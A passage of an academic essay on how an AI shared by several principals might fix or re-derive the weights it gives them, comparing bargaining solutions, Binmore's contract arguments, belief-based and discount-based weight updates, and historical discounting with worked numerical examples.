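A supporter of fixed weights can reply that B might have found the new application instead. If each principal had been equally likely to find it, each would have expected (1.789 + 0.447) / 2 = 1.118 under fixed weights and only 1.061 under the even split. But B never agreed to take that risk. When the principals foresaw the doubling, their agreement compensated B with 69 per cent of the machine in the ordinary case. Here B had only half the machine before the change, so it bore the risk without compensation.

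### Monotonicity

B's complaint corresponds to strong monotonicity, the condition that enlarging the feasible set should never hurt anyone if the disagreement point stays the same. Fixed weights violate this condition in the doubling example. The egalitarian solution always satisfies it because it moves from the disagreement point along the line of equal gains until it reaches the frontier, and enlarging the feasible set can only push the frontier further out along that line.

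Kalai and Smorodinsky's own axiom, individual monotonicity, is weaker because it protects a party only when the other party's best possible result is unchanged. In the doubling example, it protects A, who doesn't need protection, but doesn't apply to B.

Re-deriving the weights doesn't guarantee either kind of monotonicity. Suppose the AI can run a shared system in three ways, worth (0, 1), (0.7, 0.7) and (1, 0) to A and B, and can also mix them. Equal weights and all three bargaining solutions select (0.7, 0.7). An engineer then discovers a fourth way, worth (0.5, 0.95).

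With fixed equal weights, the AI switches to the new option because its total is 1.45 rather than 1.4, and A drops from 0.7 to 0.5. If the AI re-derives the weights from the Nash solution, it mixes the second and fourth options, which gives A 0.63 and B 0.79. A loses less this way, but still ends up worse off even though the engineer has only added an option. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both stay at (0.7, 0.7), but they leave the new option unused.

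So B's complaint supports particular bargaining rules. Principals who want to guarantee that new opportunities never hurt them need the egalitarian solution, which requires them to agree on units for comparing their utilities. The Nash solution reliably protects B only when the change just rescales A's utility.

Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, rejects individual monotonicity altogether. The usual defence of this axiom is that A's bargaining position has improved. Binmore replies that this is false in the most natural models of bargaining, where self-interested parties make simultaneous demands or take turns making offers. This is a good objection to the axiom as a prediction of what negotiators will do, but it has less force against an AI that re-derives weights as an arbitrator would.

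### When only the threat changes

Now suppose computing is still as useful to A as before, but another provider makes A an offer worth 0.5 and B gets no such offer. If the offer counts as A's disagreement point, the Nash solution gives A 0.843 and B 0.538, as it did after the coin toss in the previous section. A's share of the machine rises from 50 to 71 per cent, and A's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.61.

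The machine is no more productive than before, and A stays. But B has lost almost a quarter of its utility because the weights were re-derived to reflect an offer that A never accepted. This time, fixed weights would have protected B.

Some would call the new division fair because the parties should divide what cooperation adds, and under an even split A now gains only 0.207 by staying while B gains 0.707. A may also have worked or paid for its alternative. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) cites psychological experiments in which people considered a division fair if each person's gain was proportional to that person's worth. If people measure gains from what each could get alone, a better alternative for A changes the fair division. But according to the same literature, which baseline people use and what they count as worth depend heavily on context.

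Others would call it a reward for power, since A's offer has done nothing for B or for the shared system. Binmore defends the Nash solution as a prediction, but he agrees in the 1988 paper that it "has no merit as an ethical concept", because ethical judgments require comparing people's utilities and Nash's axioms exclude such comparisons. Rewarding threats also encourages principals to spend money on better ones.

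Which answer is more convincing depends on how A got the offer. An alternative that A spent years developing has a better claim to be counted than one A got by withholding something B needs. The Nash formula uses only the principals' utilities, so it treats these two cases alike. To distinguish between them, an AI would need a theory of which outside options are legitimate, and none of the three bargaining solutions provides one.

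### Threat point or constraint?

There is also a technical reason to doubt the figure of 71 per cent. Binmore distinguishes two possible disagreement points. In a wage negotiation, the exit point is what the parties get if one of them leaves for good, and the impasse point is what they get while the dispute lasts, for example during a strike. Labor economists traditionally used the exit point, which Binmore thinks is usually a mistake.

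The argument relies on a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two parties take turns making offers and each delay leaves both worse off. If they are equally patient, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as the time between offers shrinks towards zero, with the impasse point as the disagreement point. The exit option only sets a minimum on what each party accepts. If A gets 0.707 by staying, a threat to leave for 0.5 isn't credible, so B can ignore it.

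If the shared machine is idle during talks, the impasse point is (0, 0), so A's offer of 0.5 makes no difference and the split stays even. An offer of 0.8 would change the split, giving A exactly 0.8, with 64 per cent of the machine. Treating the same offer as the disagreement point would give A 0.935, with 87 per cent.

The outcome of bargaining therefore depends heavily on what the AI does during the dispute. If it keeps running with the old weights while the principals negotiate, the impasse point after the doubling is (1.789, 0.447). That point is already efficient, so A has no reason to concede anything and B cannot gain by bargaining. If the AI instead stops until they agree, both start from zero and the Nash solution gives them half each. So a contract clause about service during disputes could matter more to B than the choice between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky.

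When a new deal would benefit both sides, they may distrust each other and want to change the terms gradually. Either might stop partway and demand a renegotiation. Binmore shows that, under the Nash solution, renegotiating leaves the original deal unchanged only if the parties' utilities move in a straight line from the old point to the new one. On that line the ratio of their remaining gains stays constant, so bargaining again from any point on it leads to the same deal.

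### Binmore's argument about enforcement

Binmore's later work gives a different argument for equal gains, which depends on whether anyone can enforce the agreement. It begins with what the philosopher John Rawls called the original position, a thought experiment that Harsanyi also used. People choose the terms of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which member they will turn out to be. Harsanyi concluded that they would choose utilitarian terms. Rawls thought they would give priority to whoever ends up worst off.

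According to Binmore, people who agree on a contract before they know who they are will choose a utilitarian one if an outside party will enforce it after they find out, and an egalitarian one otherwise.

In the doubled computing example, each person behind the veil has an even chance of becoming A or B. The 80–20 division has the highest average utility, 1.118, so both would agree to it if a court could enforce it. Under this fixed-weight outcome, whoever became B would have to accept a utility of 0.447.

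Without a court, the losing party can demand a new draw. Rasmusen (1995), in *Review of Game Theory and the Social Contract*, describes the imaginary "game of morals" that Binmore uses for this case. Any player can call everyone back behind the veil at any time to reshuffle their positions, knowing that someone else may then call for another reshuffle. Whoever gets 0.447 will call for a reshuffle immediately, because a new draw is worth 1.118 on average, so the 80–20 division can never last. The only efficient division that neither person wants to reopen gives each of them 0.894, which is less than the 1.118 average.

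Harsanyi and Rawls thought people would honor the original deal out of moral commitment or natural duty. In *Jeremy Bentham*, Binmore (2011) dismisses both as invented means of enforcement, no better than an appeal to "Mumbo-Jumbo".

The argument supports fixed weights for two companies whose contract a court will uphold, because they have an outside enforcer. Two states that run a system together, with no court above them, are closer to the second case. The enforcer must also be disinterested. Binmore (2007) notes in *The Origins of Fair Play* that the utilitarian conclusion fails if government officials have interests of their own. The same problem arises if the developer who controls the weights does other business with one of the principals.

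Rasmusen criticises Binmore for taking the rules of the game as given. Players can benefit from new rules that make misbehaviour less worthwhile, even if the rules also apply to them. This seems especially relevant to a shared AI, because its principals are designing part of the game. If they could build the system so that nobody could reopen the weights, then by Binmore's own reasoning they would arrive at the utilitarian contract.

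"Egalitarian" is also a slightly misleading name for Binmore's result. In the general version, each party has a social index, a number expressing how much that party counts in its society, and the contract equalizes the ratio of gain to index. A party with twice the index gets twice the gain. Binmore expects social evolution to change the indices until the egalitarian outcome coincides with the Nash solution. In the doubled example, A would start with 20 per cent of the machine under equal indices and eventually have half, when A's index was twice B's.

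If that is right, custom gradually comes to approve whatever bargaining power would have produced. Binmore accepts this, and argues that fairness evolved to balance power, not to replace it. In *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, Ślepowroński points out that the theory therefore allows very unequal outcomes, and argues that it fails to justify egalitarian policies even if it is true. One problem is that Binmore warns against applying small-scale norms to large institutions and then tries to do so himself. An agreement between states over an AI would be even further removed from the food sharing for which those norms evolved.

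The right to reopen a deal also does little for a party that can't leave. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, traces the egalitarian result to the condition that the worse-off must have no incentive to walk away, and notes that slaves did not have that option. A principal that has moved all its data and staff onto the shared system may have a formal right to renegotiate but no practical way to use it.

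### Weights that depend on the available options

It can be rational for choices to depend on circumstances, although an AI that keeps changing its weights can look as though it has no stable values. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) defend some dependence of this kind with an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. The guest is not being irrational, even though the choice between taking an apple and taking nothing depends on what else is available.

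They consider a planner who ranks a menu of options for a group. The planner should satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on each menu, respect unanimous preferences and treat people alike. Two further conditions restrict what information the planner can use:

- People's preferences about options outside the menu don't affect the ranking.
- Removing options from the menu doesn't change the ranking of those that remain. This is called menu independence.

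They prove that no rule satisfies all five requirements, so they relax the last two in turn. Relaxing menu independence leads to menu-contingent utilitarianism. Like the relative utilitarian solution, it adds up rescaled utilities, with each person's worst option on the menu at 0 and the best at 1. Relaxing the other requirement leads to setting-contingent utilitarianism, which rescales utilities over all conceivable options, including those not currently available. The first rule re-derives the weights when the menu changes, and the second fixes them once for the whole setting.

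A new option changes menu-contingent weights only if it is better or worse for someone than everything else on the menu. The doubling raises A's best result, so the weights change, and each principal keeps half the machine.

In bargaining problems, Peitler and Schlag exclude options that leave anyone below the disagreement point. If A's outside offer of 0.5 counts as the disagreement point, A's utility can range from 0.5 to 1 and B's from 0 to 0.866. This makes A's weight 1.73 times B's and gives A 75 per cent of the machine, slightly more than under the Nash solution.

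This rule partly answers the coherence argument for fixed weights. On any single menu, the AI maximises a weighted sum and satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, whereas the Nash solution does not always satisfy them. The AI's choices are inconsistent only between menus. That inconsistency still matters, because Myerson's theorems show that principals who rescale after each change can miss gains from trading across situations.

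Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, because they think a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve. For policymakers who face a series of decisions, they recommend the setting-contingent rule, because it keeps those decisions consistent over time. Both situations apply to a shared AI, which carries out a bargain through a long series of decisions. They also warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each application could justify almost any choice. Under the menu-contingent rule, whoever decides which options count as available to a shared AI can indirectly change the weights.

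### Disagreement about the rule

Principals who agree that the weights should change with circumstances still have to choose a rule for re-deriving them. The choice makes a large difference in the two examples.

| Rule | A's share when computing is twice as useful to A | A's share with an outside option of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 80% | 50% |
| Nash, outside option only a constraint | 50% | 50% |
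| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50% | 68% |
| Nash, outside option as threat point | 50% | 71% |
| Menu-contingent utilitarianism | 50% | 75% |
| Egalitarian | 20% | 83% |

After a change, each principal knows which rule suits them. A would choose fixed weights after the doubling and the egalitarian solution after the outside offer, and B would oppose A both times.

They could also disagree in good faith. Ślepowroński discusses an example of Binmore's in which Adam and Eve must choose one of ten places to meet. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Three of the places are serious candidates, each supported by a respectable principle. One is worth 28 to Adam and 26 to Eve, which gives each a gain of 24. Another, worth 34 and 22, has the largest product of gains. A third, worth 40 and 18, has the largest total.

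In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) argue that principals may reasonably disagree over which measure of joint welfare is fair, and that separate AI systems trained on different measures may then fail to cooperate. In their experiments, standard learning methods led to this failure in games where the players' positions were asymmetric. Agents that could switch between norms cooperated significantly more, but some failures remained because an agent that accommodates other norms more readily is also easier to exploit.

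These were separate agents, but principals sharing a single AI would face the same disagreement whenever its weights came up for revision. Fixed weights have an advantage here because A and B can accept an even split for different reasons, without ever having to agree on a general theory of fairness.

The disagreement has limits. Stastny and colleagues describe a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), where no impartial measure of welfare favours the second. In symmetric problems, impartial measures all support the same outcome if the parties can use a shared coin toss. In the doubling example, the rules that ignore units all give A half the machine. A and B can therefore deal with that case without settling every difference between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, but they must decide whether their utilities are comparable.

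The principals could also negotiate over the terms. *Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) simulates 20 stakeholders who bargain over an AI system's fairness threshold, the weight it puts on harms, and how much accuracy they will give up. A two-stage procedure that set the scope using medians and then applied Nash bargaining reached agreement in all 150 rounds. Its total stakeholder satisfaction was 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. Requiring unanimity never produced an agreement. The score measures how satisfied the bargaining stakeholders were, so it doesn't show whether the terms would be fair to the people the system affects.

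Principals who agree to re-derive the weights without settling on a rule also need to decide what the AI will do if they can't agree on one. If it uses the old weights, whoever benefits from them can keep them by refusing every proposal. After the doubling, A could keep 80 per cent of the machine this way, as it would have under fixed weights.

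## The case for a rule, agreed at the start, that moves the weights

A pre-agreed adjustment rule avoids a deadlock over new terms, because the AI applies it without asking anyone to agree again.

When principals hold different beliefs or discount the future at different rates, efficiency requires a rule, agreed at the start, that moves the weights. Efficiency also determines how the weights move.

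### A bet about a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the effect of different beliefs with a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. It can cut the cake in half or give all of it to one of them. Each owner values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. They know they disagree, and neither wants to change their mind.

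Cutting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this plan, even though one of them will end up with nothing.

A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If Alice has less than a third of the total weight, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If she has between one and two thirds, the robot cuts it, and if she has more than two thirds, she gets all of it. At exactly one third, the robot is indifferent between cutting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half.

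The right weights follow from the Polytope Lemma, except that each owner's expected utility now uses that person's own probabilities. The robot can maximise the part of the weighted sum that belongs to each colour separately:

if red: w_A × 0.9 × u_A + w_B × 0.1 × u_B

if green: w_A × 0.1 × u_A + w_B × 0.9 × u_B

If the starting weights are equal, Alice has nine times Bob's weight once the robot sees a red cake. With the equal starting weights left out of the calculation, giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and cutting it scores 20. If the cake is green, the same holds with Alice and Bob swapped.

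In general, each principal's weight after a series of observations is proportional to

starting weight × the probability that principal's beliefs gave to those observations

The probability takes the AI's own actions as given. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, it maximises the sum with these moving weights at every step, using each principal's own beliefs to estimate that principal's prospects. If the principals share the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and cancel out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

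The AI in effect settles bets between its principals. Critch and Russell compare it to someone who holds the stakes while Alice and Bob bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, a question that didn't matter to either of them before the bet.

A disagreement leads to a bet only if it is large enough. The robot gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is more than twice Bob's. If each were 60 per cent sure of their colour, the ratio of their weights would be 1.5 to 1, and the robot would cut the cake whatever it saw.

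### How quickly a principal can lose influence

Even a small disagreement has a large effect over many observations, because the factors multiply. Suppose A thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening on any given day, B thinks 40 per cent, and A is right. Each day with the event multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 1.5, and each day without it divides the ratio by 1.5. After 100 days, with about 60 events, the ratio has grown by a factor of about 3,300.

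In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the rule on an agent that moves around a grid. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that it would slip to a neighbouring square on a fifth of its moves.

In a world without slips, the agent set off for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The second principal's beliefs had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the first principal's relative weight had grown sixfold. In a world with slips, the first move failed. The first principal had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover.

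At each step, Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal expected from the rest of the run by simulating it 100 times under that principal's beliefs. The second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The researchers warn that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

In a review published by the machine learning conference NIPS in 2018, one reviewer of the paper doubted that people would accept such a plan, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours the other side. This worry is reasonable in the cake example, because both owners accept the bet expecting to win, and the loser may feel differently once the other gets the cake.

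### When the AI knows better than its principals

Pitis objects that such a bargain is socially suboptimal when the AI has better information than the principals. In the cake example, Alice and Bob's expectations under the bet add up to 54, but the expected total is at most 30 under any single probability of a red cake, because only one of them gets the cake. Cutting the cake always gives a total of 40.

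If the AI thinks red and green are equally likely, it expects the bet to be worth 15 to each owner, compared with 20 from cutting the cake. Whenever it puts the probability of red between one third and two thirds, it expects cutting to be better for both owners, but the rule still requires it to give the whole cake to one of them.

Critch and Russell assume that each principal knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its own mind, which answers part of this objection. If the AI has evidence that would persuade Alice and Bob, it should show it to them before they settle on a plan, and they may then have nothing left to bet on. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) suggests that a principal might even give up some weight in exchange for information the other holds.

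The objection is strongest, and fixed weights are the better choice, when the principals trust the AI's probabilities but can't examine the evidence themselves. If they don't trust its probabilities, or if they disagree about its forecasts, the belief-based rule gives each of them a stronger reason to join than fixed weights can.

The rule also depends on honest reports of what each principal believes. Another NIPS reviewer thought the rule eliminated cheating, because a principal gains influence by supplying a model that predicts well. Critch is less confident and expects principals may misstate their beliefs or exaggerate their outside options.

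The cake example supports Critch. Suppose Alice is still 90 per cent sure of red but tells the robot that she thinks the colours are equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights are 0.5 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and she gets all of it. If it is green, they are 0.5 and 0.9. Bob's weight is now less than twice hers, so the robot cuts the cake. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, because hiding her confidence spares her most of the loss if the cake is green and she still gets all of it if it is red. Bob expects only 18, less than he would get from an even split.

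The rule also doesn't respond to every change in circumstances. If A and B assigned the same probability to A getting an outside offer, its arrival leaves their weights unchanged, even if it greatly improves A's bargaining position. An event that neither of them imagined is even harder to handle, because the rule needs a probability for everything the AI might observe. It therefore doesn't help B in the last section's example, where computing unexpectedly became twice as useful to A.

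### Why different discount rates cause reversals

A discount factor measures patience. A principal with a discount factor of 0.9 values a benefit next year at 90 per cent of the same benefit now, and a benefit in two years at 81 per cent. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study groups whose members all receive the same stream of benefits but discount it at different rates. They prove that any Pareto-efficient method of combining the members' preferences must be time-inconsistent unless it makes one member a dictator. According to an early abstract of the work, *Collective Time Preferences*, this happens even when the members value each moment's benefits in the same way.

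Suppose A's discount factor is 0.9, B's is 0.3, and the AI weights them equally. It can give each of them 105 now or 160 next year.

- The 105 now is worth 105 to both of them. The 160 next year is worth 144 to A and 48 to B, an average of 96, so the AI prefers the 105.
- If both benefits come a year later, the 105 is worth 63 on average and the 160 is worth 72, so the AI prefers the 160.

The AI therefore plans to wait for the larger benefit. When the year has passed, it faces the original choice between 105 now and 160 a year later. If it weighs A and B equally again, it takes the 105, although neither principal's preferences have changed. Economists call this pattern present bias, meaning that a group is less patient about immediate choices than about later ones.

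In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv report experiments in which people chose on behalf of such groups. Three quarters of these "social planners" were present-biased, and fewer than two per cent were time-consistent. About a third behaved as though they simply added up the members' utilities, and the rest also seemed to care somewhat about how the benefits were distributed.

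### Keeping the plan by moving the weights

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that the impossibility result depends on an assumption that groups can drop. They distinguish three properties:

- **Time consistency:** if two plans begin with the same step, the group ranks them the same way before and after taking it.
- **Time invariance:** the group ranks plans for the future in the same way whatever the date.
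- **Stationarity:** at a given date, putting the same first step in front of two plans doesn't change their ranking.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group that takes its members' different discount factors into account can't have stationary preferences, as the choice between 105 and 160 shows, so it has to give up time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, so their group must be inconsistent. Millner and Heal point out that the group can stay consistent if its preferences may vary with the date.

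For a group that maximises a weighted sum, they show that this requires each member's weight after t years to be proportional to

starting weight × (discount factor)ᵗ

In the example, A's weight after one year is three times B's, because 0.9 is three times 0.3. The weighted average value of the 160 is then 0.75 × 144 + 0.25 × 48 = 120, which is more than 105, so the AI keeps to its plan.

Millner and Heal also dispute that the laboratory results show time inconsistency. The participants, acting as planners, made one-off choices between fixed streams of benefits. A test of time consistency would let them choose a plan, deliver its first instalment and then ask them to choose again. The experiments therefore show that the participants' preferences weren't stationary, as one would expect from people trying to respect different discount rates. Millner and Heal also cite a study of data on actual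 households by Adams and colleagues, which strongly rejected a model with one common discount factor and constant weights but found considerable support for a model in which the weights change over time.

The moving weights can be hard to accept because the impatient principal's influence shrinks every year. Millner and Heal defend them with a story about twin sisters who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally between Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved much of hers. A time-invariant planner ignores the past and divides what remains equally, so Bertha has to pay for Ada's spending. A time-consistent planner lets each sister keep what she has left. Millner and Heal think most people would side with Bertha.

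Ada's falling weight therefore doesn't mean the planner cares less about her. Millner and Heal show that the moving weights are equivalent to constant weights on each person's utility over the whole period, including the part already past. Similarly, in the cake example, the starting weights stay fixed if the robot applies them to the complete plan before it sees the colour. The principals bargain once, over the starting weights. The adjustment rule converts those weights into instructions the AI can use partway through the plan, when only the remaining decisions matter.

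If A and B differ in both beliefs and patience, the AI can apply both rules. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal gave to the observations, and then by that principal's discount factor once for each year that has passed.

### Pitis's procrastinator

Pitis reaches the same rule from an example about work and play, in which one agent has two objectives that could just as well belong to two principals. A period of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a period of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values with equal weights.

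| Plan | Total value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. In the next period, the agent faces the same four plans with the same values, so it plays again and puts off work for another period. It never starts working and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

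After one period of play, Pitis's rule reduces the weight on play to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent starts working, as it planned.

Pitis also proves that an agent whose preferences ignore the past can't consistently serve principals who discount at different rates. Suppose one principal is indifferent between two future plans and the other isn't. Only the second principal's preference can then affect the choice, so the agent must discount the difference between the plans at that principal's rate. If the principals swap places, the agent must use the other rate. It can't do both unless the rates are equal. Weights that depend on the past remove the conflict, and the AI needs to store only one extra number for each principal.

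In Pitis's version, a principal's discount factor may depend on the situation and on what the AI does, so the weights can respond to events as well as to the date. The rule fixes only the ratios between the weights, leaving open the AI's own overall discount factor and therefore the absolute size of the weights. Pitis calls the choice of that factor a normative question and warns against accepting a solution just because it seems to work.

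### A hotel that should wait two years

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, give an example in which both principals receive the same money and differ only in patience. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. That year, each pays $1 million and earns nothing, and in every later year each earns $6 million. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

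| Years before expanding | Value to Alice ($m) | Value to Bob ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand immediately and Bob never wants to. The total is highest if the AI waits exactly two years.

The expansion comes after two years of waiting because the weights move. Alice's discount factor is twice Bob's, so her relative weight doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4. In any year, expanding now instead of a year later gains her $0.67 million and costs him $1.67 million, measured from that year. Her gain multiplied by her relative weight is 0.67 in the first year, 1.33 in the second and 2.67 in the third, when it first exceeds his loss.

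An AI that reset to equal weights every year would always find that Bob's loss was larger, so it would put off the expansion forever, which is Bob's favourite outcome and Alice's least favourite. The procrastinating agent favoured play in the same way. In both examples, resetting to equal weights looks even-handed each time but gives the impatient side everything it wants.

Moving weights have the opposite long-run effect. In Pitis's example, the weight on work is 1.8 times the weight on play after one period and about 357 times after ten. Bahmani and colleagues show that the most patient principal eventually decides everything, and the others' preferences only break ties. An impatient principal should therefore secure its benefits early, because it will have little influence later.

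The best plan requires the AI to keep track of time. Bahmani and colleagues call a strategy memoryless if it depends only on the current situation. The hotel looks the same in every year before the expansion, so a memoryless AI must expand at once, never expand, or choose at random. If it has a one-in-four chance of expanding each year, the expected total is $13.67 million, which is better than expanding at once or never, but worse than waiting exactly two years.

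Giving up the memory doesn't make the planning easier either. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether any memoryless strategy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even with two principals who receive identical rewards, so no known method solves every large case quickly. If the AI can count steps, it can find the best strategy in polynomial time, which means the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. The method first finds the plan that the most patient principal would want in the long run, then works backwards to find which early departures from that plan are worth making.

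This result requires the principals' discount factors to be reasonably far apart. If they are almost equal, the patient principal takes a very long time to become dominant, and the number of steps the AI has to examine can grow exponentially. In tests on randomly generated problems, the method's running time grew only polynomially with the number of principals, up to the 101 tested.

### Letting the first planners' influence fade

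A perfectly consistent plan gives complete control to whoever made it. Every later decision follows the preferences held at the start, even if the principals have changed their minds or new people have replaced them. Pitis thinks this is a strong reason not to rely on consistency over long periods, and writes that "our current generation should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors."

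Millner and Heal's second story is about such a change of people. A country finds enough oil to last for generations, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. They differ in how much they care about their descendants. Millner and Heal expect each generation to apply its own views afresh, because earlier and later generations have no voice in the decision. They are predicting this behaviour, not defending it. The story suggests that two companies with stable owners are more like the twins, while states that share an AI for fifty years are more like the oil country.

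One of two compromises Pitis considers is to let the first planners control a limited number of periods and then reset the weights. They lose little this way, because they discount the distant future. In the procrastination example, playing once and then working for 30 periods, whatever happens afterwards, is better for them than working forever. But the agent would play again after every reset.

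The other compromise, "historical discounting", replaces the sudden reset with a gradual one. In each period, the AI computes each principal's weight as

η × (weight under the consistent rule) + (1 − η) × (weight the current principals would choose)

where η, the fading rate, is between 0 and 1. The consistent rule multiplies the previous weight by the principal's discount factor and divides it by the AI's own. With η = 1, the original plan stays in force forever. With η = 0, each period's principals start again. In between, the past counts for less as it recedes.

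Pitis tests this with an example in which a desire for constant play gives way, over the first ten periods, to a desire for occasional play. Under the second desire, play is rewarding only if there has been none in the previous nine periods. The table's last column gives the resulting plan's value to the planners in the first period.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first planners |
|---|---|---|
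| 0.00 | Plays for 5 periods, then every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.30 | Plays for 5 periods, then every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 periods, then every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14, then plays every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23, then plays every 10 | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50, then plays every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1.00 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

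With η = 0.90, the agent adopts the new taste after 15 periods, and the first planners still get 97 per cent of the value of their preferred plan. With η = 0.98, they lose less than 0.1 per cent. They lose so little because they discount the future by at least 10 per cent per period. They would lose more if they cared almost as much about the fiftieth period as about the first.

### Who chooses the fading rate?

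If the first planners consulted only their own preferences, they would choose η = 1, because the last column of the table is highest there. Later principals whose tastes have changed would choose a lower value. Pitis presents historical discounting as a way to trade some consistency for fairness between generations, but doesn't say who should set the rate.

The rate also divides principals who are present from the beginning and never change their minds. In the original procrastination example, the agent plays whenever the weight on play is more than 0.6 times the weight on work, because play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Suppose the AI's own discount factor is 0.9, one of the options Pitis mentions, and everyone's tastes stay the same. The relative weight on play then settles at

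(1 − η) / (1 − 0.556η)

where 0.556 is play's discount factor divided by the AI's. This is 0.2 when η = 0.9, so the impatient side keeps some influence permanently, which it wouldn't under the fully consistent rule. But the ratio falls below 0.6 only if η is above 0.6. With a lower η, the agent never stops playing. To make it stop after a single period of play, η must be above 0.9. A patient principal and an impatient one will therefore want very different rates, and each could describe its choice as a reasonable compromise between past and present.

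The formula also requires the weights that the current principals would choose. Unless they keep the original ones, they need a way to set new weights in every period, most obviously a bargaining rule. The Nash and egalitarian solutions would then give different weights again, although each new bargain moves the weights only part of the way toward its result.

The founders could set η themselves and accept a value below 1 so that their successors have less reason to abandon the system. The developer or an outside body could set η instead, if the principals trust that party to be neutral between generations. Letting each generation choose its own η would defeat the purpose, because principals who disliked the inherited weights could set it to 0 and start again.

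## Does re-bargaining contradict the AI's earlier plans?

Principals who bargain again in every period can undo plans they made earlier, even if their tastes and beliefs stay the same and nothing unexpected happens.

### An outside option that everyone expects

Suppose A and B share the machine for two periods, and each adds up its utility over both. They know from the start that A will have an outside option worth 0.5 in period two. If they never reach an agreement, A gets 0.5 in total and B gets nothing.

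They can make a single Nash agreement at the start that covers both periods. An efficient plan gives A the same share each time, because one set of weights applies throughout. If x is A's utility per period, the Nash solution maximises

(2x − 0.5) × 2√(1 − x²)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2x² − 0.25x − 1 = 0, so x = 0.772. A gets about 60 per cent of the machine in both periods. The totals are 1.545 for A and 1.270 for B.

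If the AI recalculates the weights in period two, the disagreement point is (0.5, 0) with only one period left to share. The Nash solution then gives A 0.843 and B 0.538, as in the earlier examples, and A's share rises to 71 per cent. A's share rises even though its option is exactly as good as everyone expected, because the benefits of cooperating in period one are already in the past and 0.5 is now large compared with what is left to bargain over.

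Because of this option, the original plan already gave A 60 per cent of the machine instead of half, starting one period before the option exists. Re-deriving the weights increases A's share again for the same option. A's total rises to 1.615 and B's falls to 1.173, almost 0.1 less than planned. B could lose more than that if it relied on the plan, for example if it starts a project that needs 40 per cent of the machine in period two and then gets only 29 per cent.

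If B sees this coming, it won't agree to give A 60 per cent at the start. The principals might instead bargain over each period separately, which would give A half the machine in period one and 71 per cent in period two. The totals would be 1.550 for A and 1.245 for B. The AI can carry out this plan without contradicting itself, but the plan is wasteful, because a constant share of about 60 per cent would give A the same total and raise B's to 1.264.

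The waste comes from using different exchange rates in the two periods, as we would expect from Myerson's theorems on timing. In period two, the AI could give B 0.016 by taking 0.01 from A. In period one, it could give A 0.01 by taking 0.01 from B. Doing both would leave A's total unchanged and B 0.006 better off. The loss is small here, about 1.5 per cent of B's utility, but neither principal benefits from it.

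### Wanting to leave and wanting to reopen

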